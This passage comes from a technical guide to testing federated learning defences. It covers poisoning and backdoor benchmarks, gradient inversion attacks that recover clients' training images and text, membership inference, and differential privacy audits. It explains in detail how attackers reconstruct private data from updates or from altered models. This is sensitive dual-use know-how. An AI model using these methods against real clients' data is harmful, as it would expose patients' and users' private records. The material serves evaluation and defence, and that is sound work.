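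| Rule | Many rounds | Single round | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 40.5% | 75.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 41.7% | 82.6% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 54.7% | 59.5% |

Krum beats the median on average but loses to it in the worst case. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to how it selects an update, because the enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones but close to one another, and so can look like the densest group.

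The worst case is the better score for security, because an attacker who can choose will use whichever attack works. An average treats every attack on the tester's list as equally likely, so adding weak attacks improves every defence's score. But the worst case can't always separate the defences. If the tester adds IBA to the table above, all four rules score 100%. The tester should then publish the result for each attack.

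Zhang and colleagues used averages in FLPoison, the largest of these comparisons. They tested 2,040 settings, combining 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods, and evenly and unevenly distributed data. All clients took part in every round. The table shows average accuracy under eight model-poisoning attacks and the average success rate of seven data-poisoning attacks. The DnC defence removes updates that lie far out along the direction in which the updates vary most.

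| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Data-poisoning success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

On MNIST, Krum was worse than no defence against model poisoning but greatly reduced the success of data poisoning. Norm clipping helped against model poisoning but not much against data poisoning. FLTrust came first in all three columns, but its server held clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data, and many operators have no such data.

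The averages also hide which attacks did the damage. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across the defences was 50.3% under random noise and 70.1% under A Little Is Enough, barely below the 71.2% without an attack. On uneven MNIST data with FedSGD, A Little Is Enough did more damage than noise, with accuracy at 31.6% compared with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect of A Little Is Enough on CIFAR-10 to a formula that set the attack's strength too low, so this result is weak evidence that any defence can resist a well-tuned version.

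To rank defences against data poisoning, Zhang and colleagues add the share of accuracy that survives the attack to the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}+1-\text{attack success rate}.$$

The best possible defence scores about 2, and only FLAME and MultiKrum reached about 1.75. A defence that blocks the backdoor completely but halves the model's accuracy scores 1.5, and so does one that preserves accuracy but lets the backdoor succeed half the time. An operator would rarely consider these equally good, so evaluations should report accuracy and the backdoor's success rate separately.

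ByzFL, a software library by González and colleagues, builds the worst case into its scoring. A single configuration file lists the rules, attacks, numbers of attackers and levels of heterogeneity, and the library runs every combination. The sample file has two rules, two attacks, one to four attackers alongside ten honest clients, three levels of heterogeneity and three random seeds, for a total of 144 training runs. The library can also adjust the strength of two of its attacks during training to find the value that pushes the aggregate furthest from the honest mean.

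The output for each rule is a grid with the number of attackers on one axis and heterogeneity on the other, so the tester can see where the rule starts to fail. Each cell contains

$$\min_{\text{attacks}}\ \max_{\text{rounds}}\ \text{accuracy}.$$

Scoring a defence by its maximum accuracy over training rounds hides a late collapse, as may have happened in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests. Averaging accuracy over the last tenth of training and then taking the minimum over attacks would expose such a collapse and still score the defence against the most damaging attack.

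### Which clients lose accuracy

A robust rule protects the model by discounting unusual updates, which may disadvantage an honest client with unusual data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* measures this effect in three medical datasets that keep their original division: heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer records from six regions, and skin images from six centres. It compares eight aggregation rules, testing most of them with equal weights and again with weights based on the amount of data, and makes each hospital the attacker in turn.

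Without any attack, weighting the plain mean by the amount of data each hospital had raised average accuracy on the heart records from 70.9% to 74.3%, but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. The weighted median gave no influence to the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell to 58.8%.

The effect was more extreme on the skin images, where one centre held 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median returns the value at which half the total weight lies on either side, so it always returned that centre's update and ignored the other five. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under the weighted mean. If the dominant centre were malicious, it would control the model under this rule.

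With equal weights, robust rules discounted whichever hospital sent the most distant updates, which was not always the smallest hospital. On the skin images, the median gave the largest centre about half the influence it would have had under an equal split. Accuracy at the smallest centre was 76.6% with the plain mean and 91.3% with the geometric median, but average balanced accuracy across all the images fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

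An attack can also harm one hospital without much effect on the average. On the heart records, the mildest attack by average accuracy was a version of A Little Is Enough that shifts each parameter by one standard deviation. Under median aggregation, it still lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points, though it hardly changed that hospital's accuracy under the plain mean. A test should therefore report the lowest accuracy among honest clients as well as the average, and name the client.

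In peer-to-peer training each client has its own model, so a defence has to be scored for each client. *BackDFL* (2026) describes a benchmark for backdoors in this setting that also covers training with a server.

### Comparing with honest clients only

When a large hospital turns malicious, the others lose its honest data as well as suffering its attack. Even a perfect defence could not restore the missing data. To separate the two losses, the hospital study trains a further model without the attacker:

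$$\underbrace{M_{\text{attacked}}-M_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{total change}}=\underbrace{M_{\text{left out}}-M_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{lost data}}+\underbrace{M_{\text{attacked}}-M_{\text{left out}}}_{\text{attack damage}}.$$

$M$ is the model's score in each case. The table shows the result in percentage points, averaged over several attacks, when the largest hospital in each dataset is the attacker.

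| Dataset and rule | Lost data | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, median | −19.1 | +0.3 |
| Heart, weighted median | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Skin, plain mean | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Skin, median | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Skin, weighted median | −11.4 | −25.1 |

On the heart records, the median lost almost 19 points in total, nearly all of them because the hospital's data was missing. Judged by the total alone, the defence would seem to have failed. The weighted median lost only about 9 points, but the attack caused half of that loss.

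A defended model can score higher than the reference model. On the skin images, MultiKrum did 2 points better under attack than with the attacker left out, because rejecting the malicious centre led it to include another centre that it normally excluded. The comparison also fails for some attacks. In this test, A Little Is Enough used an average that included the attacker's own honest update, so the attack gave the model part of the data that the reference model lacks. The table leaves that attack out.

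The study recommends centred clipping with equal weights, which limits how far each update can lie from a reference point, but the evidence for it is mixed. When the largest hospital attacked, attack damage under this rule was at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data but 8.7 on the breast-cancer data, compared with 3.6 for the median. All the models were linear, with the skin classifier using features from a fixed network, so the results may differ for hospitals that train whole neural networks.

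### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

A random seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. It often also determines how the data is split, which clients are malicious and in which rounds the server picks them. One defence can therefore outperform another on a single seed by luck. The table gives invented accuracies under attack for two defences over five seeds.

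| Seed | Defence A | Defence B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 68% | 4 |
| 2 | 61% | 62% | −1 |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 5 |
| 4 | 66% | 62% | 4 |
| 5 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Mean | 69.0% | 65.6% | 3.4 |

A tester who ran only seed 2 would rank B first. Over all five, A leads by 3.4 points, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could account for that lead. With $n$ seeds, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of the differences $s_d$, the 95% interval is

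$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ is 2.78 for five seeds. Here $s_d$ is 2.5, so the interval runs from 0.3 to 6.5 points and just excludes zero.

This calculation uses paired runs, in which both defences face the same seeds, so a hard split or an unlucky choice of attackers affects both. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the columns as ten unrelated runs, the interval would be −3.4 to 10.2 and the comparison would be inconclusive. Pairing works only if the runs share their random choices. In the hospital study, a hospital left out of training still draws its random numbers, so the remaining hospitals process the same batches in nearly all the comparisons.

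More seeds narrow the interval quickly at first. Most of the hospital results use 20 seeds, while ByzFL's sample file uses three. For the same spread between seeds, an interval from 20 seeds is about a fifth as wide as one from three. The main BackFed and FLPoison tables have no intervals, so differences of a few points between defences may be due to chance. Intervals don't rule out chance findings in large comparisons, though. Among 2,040 comparisons with no real difference, about 100 would have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

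Chen and colleagues' $\sigma$ measures how much an attack's success varies between rounds of one run, so it does not replace repeated runs. An attack can be steady within each run but succeed with one seed and fail with another.

Repeated seeds also do not make up for a small test set. On the heart records, the worst-served hospital under the weighted mean had an accuracy of 63.0% ± 0.7 points over 20 seeds. But that hospital had only 45 test patients, and a different 45 could easily move the result by 14 points in either direction. The interval over seeds does not include this source of error.

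When there are only a few clients, such as hospitals, the tester can make each one the attacker in turn instead of choosing one at random. Choosing at random would mix the effect of the attacking hospital's size with ordinary variation between seeds.

### Tuning without seeing the test attack

The tester should fix the defence's settings before running the attacks that produce the final scores. Otherwise, a clipping threshold or detection limit may fit those attacks and fail against others. The tester can choose settings using attack-free training or a separate group of attacks, but not the test data.

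The hospital study set aside 10% of the training data to choose the learning rate, the number of rounds and the clipping radius. At the learning rate that earlier researchers had used on the breast-cancer data, 10 of 20 runs of the plain mean collapsed with no attacker present. In a single attacked run, such a collapse would have looked like a successful attack. The study chose the highest learning rate at which no run collapsed.

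This rule needed two amendments, because two of the random splits gave poor results at every learning rate, and because on the skin images it led to a rate at which accuracy never settled. The study records the date and reason for each change, so readers can judge whether the changes favoured a particular defence.

Testers should fix the defence's settings before tuning the attack against them, because a real attacker can keep adjusting after the system is in use. Tuning the defence last would fit it to an attack the testers already know.

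## Testing protection against reconstruction of training data

When gradient inversion recovers only noise instead of a client's training examples, the tester has to find out why. The update may not contain enough information to rebuild the data, or the attack may have been badly tuned. Much of the disagreement about the danger of gradient inversion comes from this ambiguity and from tests that differ widely from real training.

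### How gradient inversion works

The usual attack needs only what the server already has: the model it sent out and the update it received.

1. The attacker works out the labels of the training examples, or assumes that they are known.
2. It starts with random noise in place of each image.
3. It computes the gradient that the model would produce for these made-up images.
4. It adjusts the pixels so that this gradient comes closer to the client's.
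5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the angle between the client's gradient and the gradient for a guess $x$. A common version of the attack looks for the $x$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$1-\cos\phi(x)+\lambda R(x).$$

The mismatch, $1-\cos\phi(x)$, is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. $R(x)$ penalises images whose neighbouring pixels differ a lot, because natural images are mostly smooth, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

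An attacker can calculate the training input directly from some updates, without a search. Suppose the model's first layer computes $z=Wx+b$, and let $\delta_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to output $z_i$. The gradient for row $i$ of $W$ is $\delta_i x$, and the gradient for $b_i$ is $\delta_i$. If $\delta_i$ is not zero, dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x$ exactly. For example, if the input is (0.2, 0.9) and $\delta_i=-0.5$, the client sends (−0.1, −0.45) and −0.5, and the attacker divides them to get (0.2, 0.9).

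With a second example in the batch, the division gives a blend of the two inputs. If the second input is (0.8, 0.1) and its $\delta_i$ is −1.5, the result is (0.65, 0.3). Image models usually start with a convolution, but models for tables of patient records often start with a linear layer. A hospital that sends the gradient of a single record from such a model reveals that record.

### Servers that alter the model

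An honest-but-curious server can only use the gradients that normal training produces, while a malicious server can design a model that leaks training data. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of server on sets of 64 images.

One of their attacks, Robbing the Fed, inserts a linear layer in front of the model. Each neuron in the layer responds only to images brighter than its cutoff. Subtracting the gradients of neurons with neighbouring cutoffs leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness lies between the two. If there is only one such image, the division above recovers it exactly. With 1,000 neurons and batches of 64, the attack recovered 60 of the 64 images from CIFAR-10 and 61 of 64 from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These results are what we would expect from the design, since about 60 images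 would be alone between two cutoffs if they fell at random.

For ImageNet, the extra layer has about 150 million weights, more than ten times as many as the image model under attack, so a client that inspects the model should notice it. Another attack, Fishing, changes the model's parameters instead of adding layers, so that one example dominates the gradient. It then runs an ordinary inversion on that example.

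A test needs a separate result for each kind of server the operator wants protection from, because results for one kind do not carry over to the other. Large batches hinder an honest-but-curious server but have little effect on either of these attacks by a malicious server. Inspecting the model can expose a malicious server, but it does nothing against an honest-but-curious one.

### Scoring a reconstruction

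| Score | What it measures | Value for a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average squared difference between pixels | 0 |
| PSNR | The same error on a logarithmic scale: $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$ for pixels between 0 and 1 | Infinite |
| SSIM | Similarity of brightness, contrast and structure | 1 |
| LPIPS | Difference between the features that a trained network extracts from each image | 0 |
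| Recovered tokens | Share of words or word pieces that the attacker gets right | 100% |

None of these scores measures how much private information has leaked. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports one reconstruction of small images that had an SSIM of only 0.054 but kept recognisable structure, and another of a larger photograph that scored 0.338 but showed only traces of colour. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a reconstruction that shows the outline of a clock but not the time. The tester should decide in advance which details are private, then check whether a person or a classifier can read them from the reconstruction.

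An attack may also produce a convincing image that does not come from the client's data. GGL, an attack that uses an image generator, infers the label and produces a typical image of that class. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran GGL on the gradients of six different bird photographs and got six similar birds. Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and still got plausible images, as long as the attacker knew the label. Every test of an attack that uses a generator should include this random-noise control.

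An average score can hide the few records that leak. If an attack copies one image in ten perfectly (an SSIM of 1) and scores 0.02 on the rest, its average is 0.118, which ten unrecognisable images could also produce. The tester should therefore publish the best reconstruction and the number of records that pass a threshold fixed beforehand. The tester should also test many records. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten images per attack, but even if none of ten randomly chosen images leaks, the true share of vulnerable images could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

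### Conditions that decide success

The following results are all for an honest-but-curious server.

**Batch size and resolution.** Du and colleagues ran four attacks on a ResNet-18 image classifier, with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32×32 to 512×512 pixels. The attacks worked well when images were smaller than about 64×64 pixels and batches had fewer than about 30 images. Guo and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixels. Their proof assumes that the mismatch between gradients has a single minimum, which is not generally true of neural networks, so the bound is at best a rough guide.

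**Labels.** With one image and the usual classification loss, the last layer's gradient reveals the label. For each class, the gradient is the layer's input features multiplied by the predicted probability, or by that probability minus one if the class is the true one. The features are normally not negative, so the multiplier sets the sign. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the multipliers are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and only the true class has a negative gradient. In larger batches, repeated labels make the images harder to separate. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, Guo and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.74 when all the labels differed and 0.41 when all four were the same.

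**Local steps.** A client that takes several steps sends the sum of several gradients, each computed on a slightly different model. Du and colleagues tried to reconstruct eight CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes) from updates covering one to eight steps. LPIPS rose from 0.005 after one step to 0.12 after four and 0.23 after eight. They treat a reconstruction that scores above 0.1 as unrecognisable. In real training, a client may take hundreds of steps.

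Guo and colleagues also conclude that FedAvg resists the attack, but their results support this less clearly when the server knows the client's local settings and can simulate its training. With simulation and batches of 16, SSIM was 0.51 after one pass over the data and 0.53 after five. Without simulation, it was 0.15 and 0.13. But in Du and colleagues' tests with up to ten small batches, knowing the settings made almost no difference. FedAvg makes reconstruction harder, but a tester should still give the attacker the local settings because the server often chooses them.

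**Normalisation statistics.** Many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values by their mean and variance in the current batch. Clients may send running averages of these statistics with their updates. By default, the new running average is 90% of the old one, which the server knows, plus 10% of the batch's own mean. Valadi and colleagues reverse this calculation:

$$\mu_{\text{batch}}=10\,\mu_{\text{new}}-9\,\mu_{\text{old}}.$$

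An attacker can calculate the exact mean of a client's batch from the batch-normalisation running means before and after the client's update. With a momentum of 0.1, if the server sent a running mean of 2.0 and the client returns 2.3, the batch mean was 5.0. Earlier attacks had used 2.3 as the batch mean. Using the exact statistics instead raised SSIM, which measures how similar the reconstructed images are to the originals, from 0.030 to 0.054 on one version of ResNet-18. The calculation works only when the client takes a single local step.

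**Architecture.** Guo and colleagues found that recovering one image from ResNet-50 was harder than recovering 64 images from the smaller ResNet-18. Du and colleagues found that removing skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, made reconstruction much harder.

They also found that an attack can work better when it matches less of the update. On GoogleNet, an attack that matched the whole gradient had an LPIPS of 0.20 (lower means a closer reconstruction), while one that matched only the first multi-scale block, which holds 2.3% of the parameters, had 0.09. A test that matches only full gradients can therefore miss a leak.

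**Stage of training.** Du and colleagues trained nine models on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked each one in every round. The attacks worked mainly in early rounds. For one model, VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 after about round 15. Guo and colleagues explain this by showing that different images produce more similar gradients once a model is well trained. Testing only a finished model would miss the clients who take part in the first rounds, when the risk is greatest.

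### Modern image models

Valadi and colleagues tried to give the attacker every reasonable advantage. In most of their tests, the client trained on one image for one step, and the attacker knew the label. For ImageNet, they took the most vulnerable of five candidate images and attacked each model 30 times, tuning the attack for each one.

| Models | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | Partly recognisable |
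| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, one image | Nothing recognisable |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T | CIFAR-10, first layers adapted to small images | Accurate |
| Three object detectors | Street and household scenes, normal training | Nothing recognisable |
| YOLOv8-nano, one of those detectors | The same scenes, with fixed normalisation statistics | Faint structure |

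They conclude that reconstruction is unlikely for modern image models in their standard configurations if the server is honest but curious and has no learned knowledge of what the images look like.

The attack had to be strong enough for these failures to be evidence of protection. On YOLOv8-nano, the mismatch changed by only about $10^{-10}$ between random noise and the true image. Single-precision arithmetic could not resolve this change, so the attack produced a uniform image and a tester would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. With double precision, the attack produced a faint reconstruction.

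Valadi and colleagues also devised a check that does not depend on the attack's optimiser. The tester, who knows the true image, moves from random noise towards it in small steps and checks at each step whether any of ten random moves of the same length reduces the mismatch more. During normal training, a random move did so at 88% to 97% of the points for the three detectors, so the mismatch gave the attack almost no guidance towards the true image. For YOLOv8-nano with fixed statistics, no random move did better at any point.

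The check takes about a tenth of the computation of one attack run, but it can only rule out reconstruction. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T passed it on CIFAR-10 but still resisted the attack. On full-size ImageNet images, the random moves never won for any model, so even the resistant models passed and the check was useless.

The study's main weakness is that it tests only one target image in each setting, and the ImageNet target was chosen for its vulnerability on Swin-T, not on the other models. Valadi and colleagues also exclude attackers with trained image generators or similar knowledge. They cite one such attack, GradViT, which reconstructed 224×224 images from vision transformers. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues report that a newer attack recovers fine detail by first aligning the directions of the gradients and then refining the image. Small medical models trained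 on low-resolution images resemble the configurations that Valadi and colleagues found vulnerable.

Such limits affect decisions about real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure, and Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion might expose patients' data. The project was not extended. It used tabular data, so the reassuring results for images would not have established whether its patients' data were at risk.

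### Text

An attacker can learn words from a client's text without any search. The non-zero entries in the gradient of a language model's input layer normally show which words the text contains, as with the word counts that McMahan and colleagues described. They don't show the order of the words, but the list alone can be revealing.

Du and colleagues describe a stronger attack, in which a malicious server switches off a language model's attention layers, which mix information between words, and inserts layers that separate the words again. But they consider the threat to language models limited, because training batches are huge (up to 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3) and clients often send only part of the update. The first reason does not apply to a phone that fine-tunes a model on a few messages. Most tests of text recovery used classification, while deployed language models mostly generate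 text, so neither these tests nor Du and colleagues' assessment is a good guide to the risk for such a phone.

Counting recovered tokens can also be misleading. For the sentence "The patient tested positive for HIV", an attacker who recovers everything except "HIV" gets 83% of the words but not the diagnosis, while an attacker who recovers only "positive" and "HIV" gets 33% of the words and learns the diagnosis. A tester can plant invented names, numbers and diagnoses in the training text and count how many the attack recovers.

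### Noise, clipping, pruning and altered representations

Clients can disguise an update before sending it by adding random noise, clipping large values, or pruning the update, which sets its smallest entries to zero. Soteria alters the data representation behind the last layer's gradient, which amounts to masking part of that gradient. The table shows the SSIM that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with one image per update and an untrained ResNet-18. Inverting Gradients is the standard search described above. GIAS also adjusts an image generator.

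| Defence | Inverting Gradients | GIAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Clipping | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Pruning | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Soteria | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| CENSOR | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Soteria appeared to protect well against the standard attack but did almost nothing against GIAS. Clipping had little effect on either attack, partly because it shrinks the whole gradient without changing its direction, and the standard attack compares only directions.

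An attacker can also adapt to these defences. The zeros in a pruned update show which entries to ignore, and the length of a clipped update reveals the threshold. Soteria's mask is a fixed function of the model and the input, so the attacker can try to reproduce it. Attacks that use generators can apply the defence's transformation to their own gradients before comparing them with the update they observed.

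Du and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about simple defences. They simulated 100 clients and ran three attacks, including ROG, which was designed to work on disguised gradients. Rounding every gradient entry to two bits blocked the attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 5% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but clipping again failed. However, they count a loss of up to 30% as acceptable, so their general claim that simple processing preserves accuracy is too strong.

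### CENSOR

CENSOR replaces the client's gradient with a random one perpendicular to it. For each layer, the client draws a random vector, removes the part that points along the true gradient and rescales the rest to the original length. It repeats this 20 times and sends the version that lowers its loss most. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 86% with or without the defence.

It is surprising that training works at all. For a convex loss $L$, a step along a perpendicular vector $v$ cannot help, because

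$$L(w-\eta v)\ge L(w)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L(w),v\rangle=L(w).$$

A neural network's loss is not convex, so some steps perpendicular to the gradient may still lower it. But *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) reports an error in CENSOR that leaves its output partly aligned with the true gradient. When Ren and Zhang corrected the error, training sometimes failed.

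The published algorithm can also leave the gradient unprotected. It starts with the true gradient as the best candidate and replaces it only if a perpendicular one lowers the loss. If none of the 20 perpendicular candidates does, the client sends the true gradient. This could explain why Zhang and colleagues could recognise some reconstructed images when the client drew one or five candidates, but not when it drew 10 or 20. A tester should record how often the client sends the true gradient, and measure the angle between the true gradient and the one sent.

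Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that imitated the defence many times and averaged the results. SSIM on ImageNet was 0.009 with and without the adaptation. This is a weak test, because random perpendicular vectors mostly cancel out when averaged. A better attack would use the length of each layer's gradient, which CENSOR leaves unchanged. An attacker with a list of suspected records could compute these lengths for each record and look for a match.

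### NODE

Ren and Zhang proposed NODE in November 2026. It keeps the true gradient and adds noise perpendicular to it, scaled so that the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and the update always equals a chosen $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. Because the noise shrinks with the gradient, it should disturb the end of training less than noise of a fixed size.

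The comparison of defences used CIFAR-10, three clients, one local step per round and five attacks. The last two columns of the table give the structural similarity index (SSIM).

| Defence | Accuracy | Average attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Weak noise | 87.1% | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Strong noise | 85.1% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
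| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Gradient dropout | 87.8% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| NODE, $\alpha=0.2$ | 90.3% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| NODE, $\alpha=0.1$ | 89.3% | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Pruning protects well on average but fails almost completely against CI-Net, which trains an image generator during the attack. The tested model used sigmoid activations, which make it easier to attack. Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net works only on models with sigmoid activations, so the worst-case figures probably overstate the danger to most current models.

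NODE had the best balance of accuracy and protection in this comparison, but all five attacks are older than NODE and none was designed for it. An attacker could adapt by averaging several updates from the same client. If the client trained on the same data while the model hardly changed, averaging 100 updates would raise the cosine from 0.1 to about 0.7. In Ren and Zhang's own tests, CI-Net reconstructed images at $\alpha=0.7$ with an SSIM of 0.96. In practice the model changes between rounds, which would weaken the attack, so a tester should try it with small learning rates and clients that take part in every round.

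NODE also helps an attacker check a list of suspected records against an update. If the update came from a single record, that record's gradient has a cosine similarity of exactly $\alpha$ with the update, while an unrelated record's gradient would usually have one near zero. Because NODE allows this check, it cannot provide differential privacy, although Ren and Zhang claim that it gives the same guarantee as ordinary noise.

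## Testing protection against membership inference, and auditing differential privacy

An attacker who uses membership inference learns only whether a record or a client was part of training, but that can be sensitive. If several hospitals train a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who finds out that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has HIV. Membership inference is also the standard tool for auditing differential privacy, which limits how well any such attack can work.

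### What the server and other clients observe

Models usually fit their training records better than new ones, so a low loss on a record is a sign of membership. In federated training, an attacker can look for this sign repeatedly. The server receives each participating client's model in every round, unless secure aggregation hides it. A fellow client receives only the shared model, but gets a new version every time it takes part.

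The loss alone is a poor guide, because some records are easy to classify even for a model that never trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) to correct for this. The attacker:

1. trains many models of its own, some with the record and some without it;
2. measures each model's loss on the record;
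3. fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the record and another to the rest;
4. measures the target model's loss $\ell$ and compares its likelihood under the two curves.

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{record in training})}{p(\ell\mid\text{record not in training})}$$

The attacker declares the record a member if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 with the record and 2.0 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. A loss of 0.8 is then about 15 times as likely if the record is a member. For an easy record with averages of 0.7 and 0.8, the same loss would be almost equally likely whether or not the record was a member.

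A server in federated learning can often do without the extra models, because it can estimate the loss for a non-member from the other clients' models, which have not trained on the target client's records. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats this comparison in each round and combines the results. If ten rounds each gave a ratio of 1.5 and were independent, the combined ratio would be about 58. The real gain is smaller because successive models resemble one another.

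### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that applies one loss threshold to every record. On a CIFAR-10 model, it was good at recognising non-members but useless for identifying members. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it most strongly predicted membership.

They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attack finds, at a very low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Consider 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data:

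| Attack | Accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 60%, FPR 40% | 60% | 60 | 3,960 |
| TPR 10%, FPR 0.1% | 55% | 10 | about 10 |

The less accurate attack is far more dangerous to the people it flags, since about half of them really are members.

Another common score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC can fall while the privacy risk rises. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from an experiment with ten clients on CIFAR-100. When two of the clients clipped their gradients and added light noise, the AUC of an attack that tracks the loss over time fell from 0.65 to 0.54, but the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose from 10.5% to 15.6%.

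The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of score. When all ten clients used the same defence, a version of FedMIA found only 1.4% of members at that FPR. SeqMIA, which feeds each record's history of losses and predictions into a neural network, found 46.8% with the defence and 10.6% when no client was defended. The defence also lowered accuracy by 16 points.

Against undefended clients, FedMIA's TPR rose from 12.6% with evenly mixed data to 76% with an uneven Dirichlet split at 0.5. Part of this increase may come from the choice of non-members, because Bai and colleagues took nine tenths of them from other clients. If a client holds mostly pictures of a few classes, an attack can rule out many non-members by recognising which classes the client has. To separate this effect from a real increase in exposure, a tester should also compare members with unseen records of the same classes.

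LiRA takes a lot of compute because it requires training many extra models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of test loss to training loss is closely related to LiRA's success. An operator can monitor this ratio with almost no extra compute, but it is based on average losses, so it cannot show which records are exposed.

### The definition of differential privacy

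Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data, and let $A$ be the training algorithm, including its random noise. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $R$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in R]+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one person's data can hardly change the probability of any outcome. The term $\delta$ allows a probability to exceed the limit set by $\varepsilon$ by a small amount, typically one in 100,000 or less. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that with $\varepsilon=5$, an attacker who initially sees a 10% chance that someone took part could become 94% certain.

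A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. Record-level privacy hides a single record, while client-level privacy hides everything a client holds. If a phone holds 600 messages and the guarantee for one message is $\varepsilon=0.1$, the standard rule for groups gives a much weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon=60$ for all 600 together, and $\delta$ grows too. Record-level privacy may still be the right goal for hospitals when each patient has one record and the hospital's participation is public.

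The definition above covers adding or removing data. An attacker may instead know that a person took part and try to find out which of two possible records that person contributed. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reports audits on Purchase100 in which the measured leakage exceeded the proved add-or-remove limit. An audit that swaps records therefore has to use a limit proved for swaps, or it may report a bug that doesn't exist.

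### Noise from the server and noise from the clients

In the usual client-level method, the server adds the noise to the sum of the clipped updates. This protects clients from anyone who sees the resulting model, but not from the server, which sees the updates before the noise. Clients who do not trust the server can add the noise themselves, at a price. Suppose 100 clients take part and hiding one update requires noise of size $\sigma$:

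| Who adds the noise | Noise in the average update | Protects an update from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Server, once | $\sigma/100$ | No |
| Each client, in full | $\sigma/10$ | Yes |
| Each client, one tenth, with secure aggregation | $\sigma/100$ | Yes, if the server sees only the sum |

When each client adds a share of the noise, the privacy guarantee depends on enough clients reporting. If half of them drop out, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is only 71% of what the proof assumes, so a test should include dropouts.

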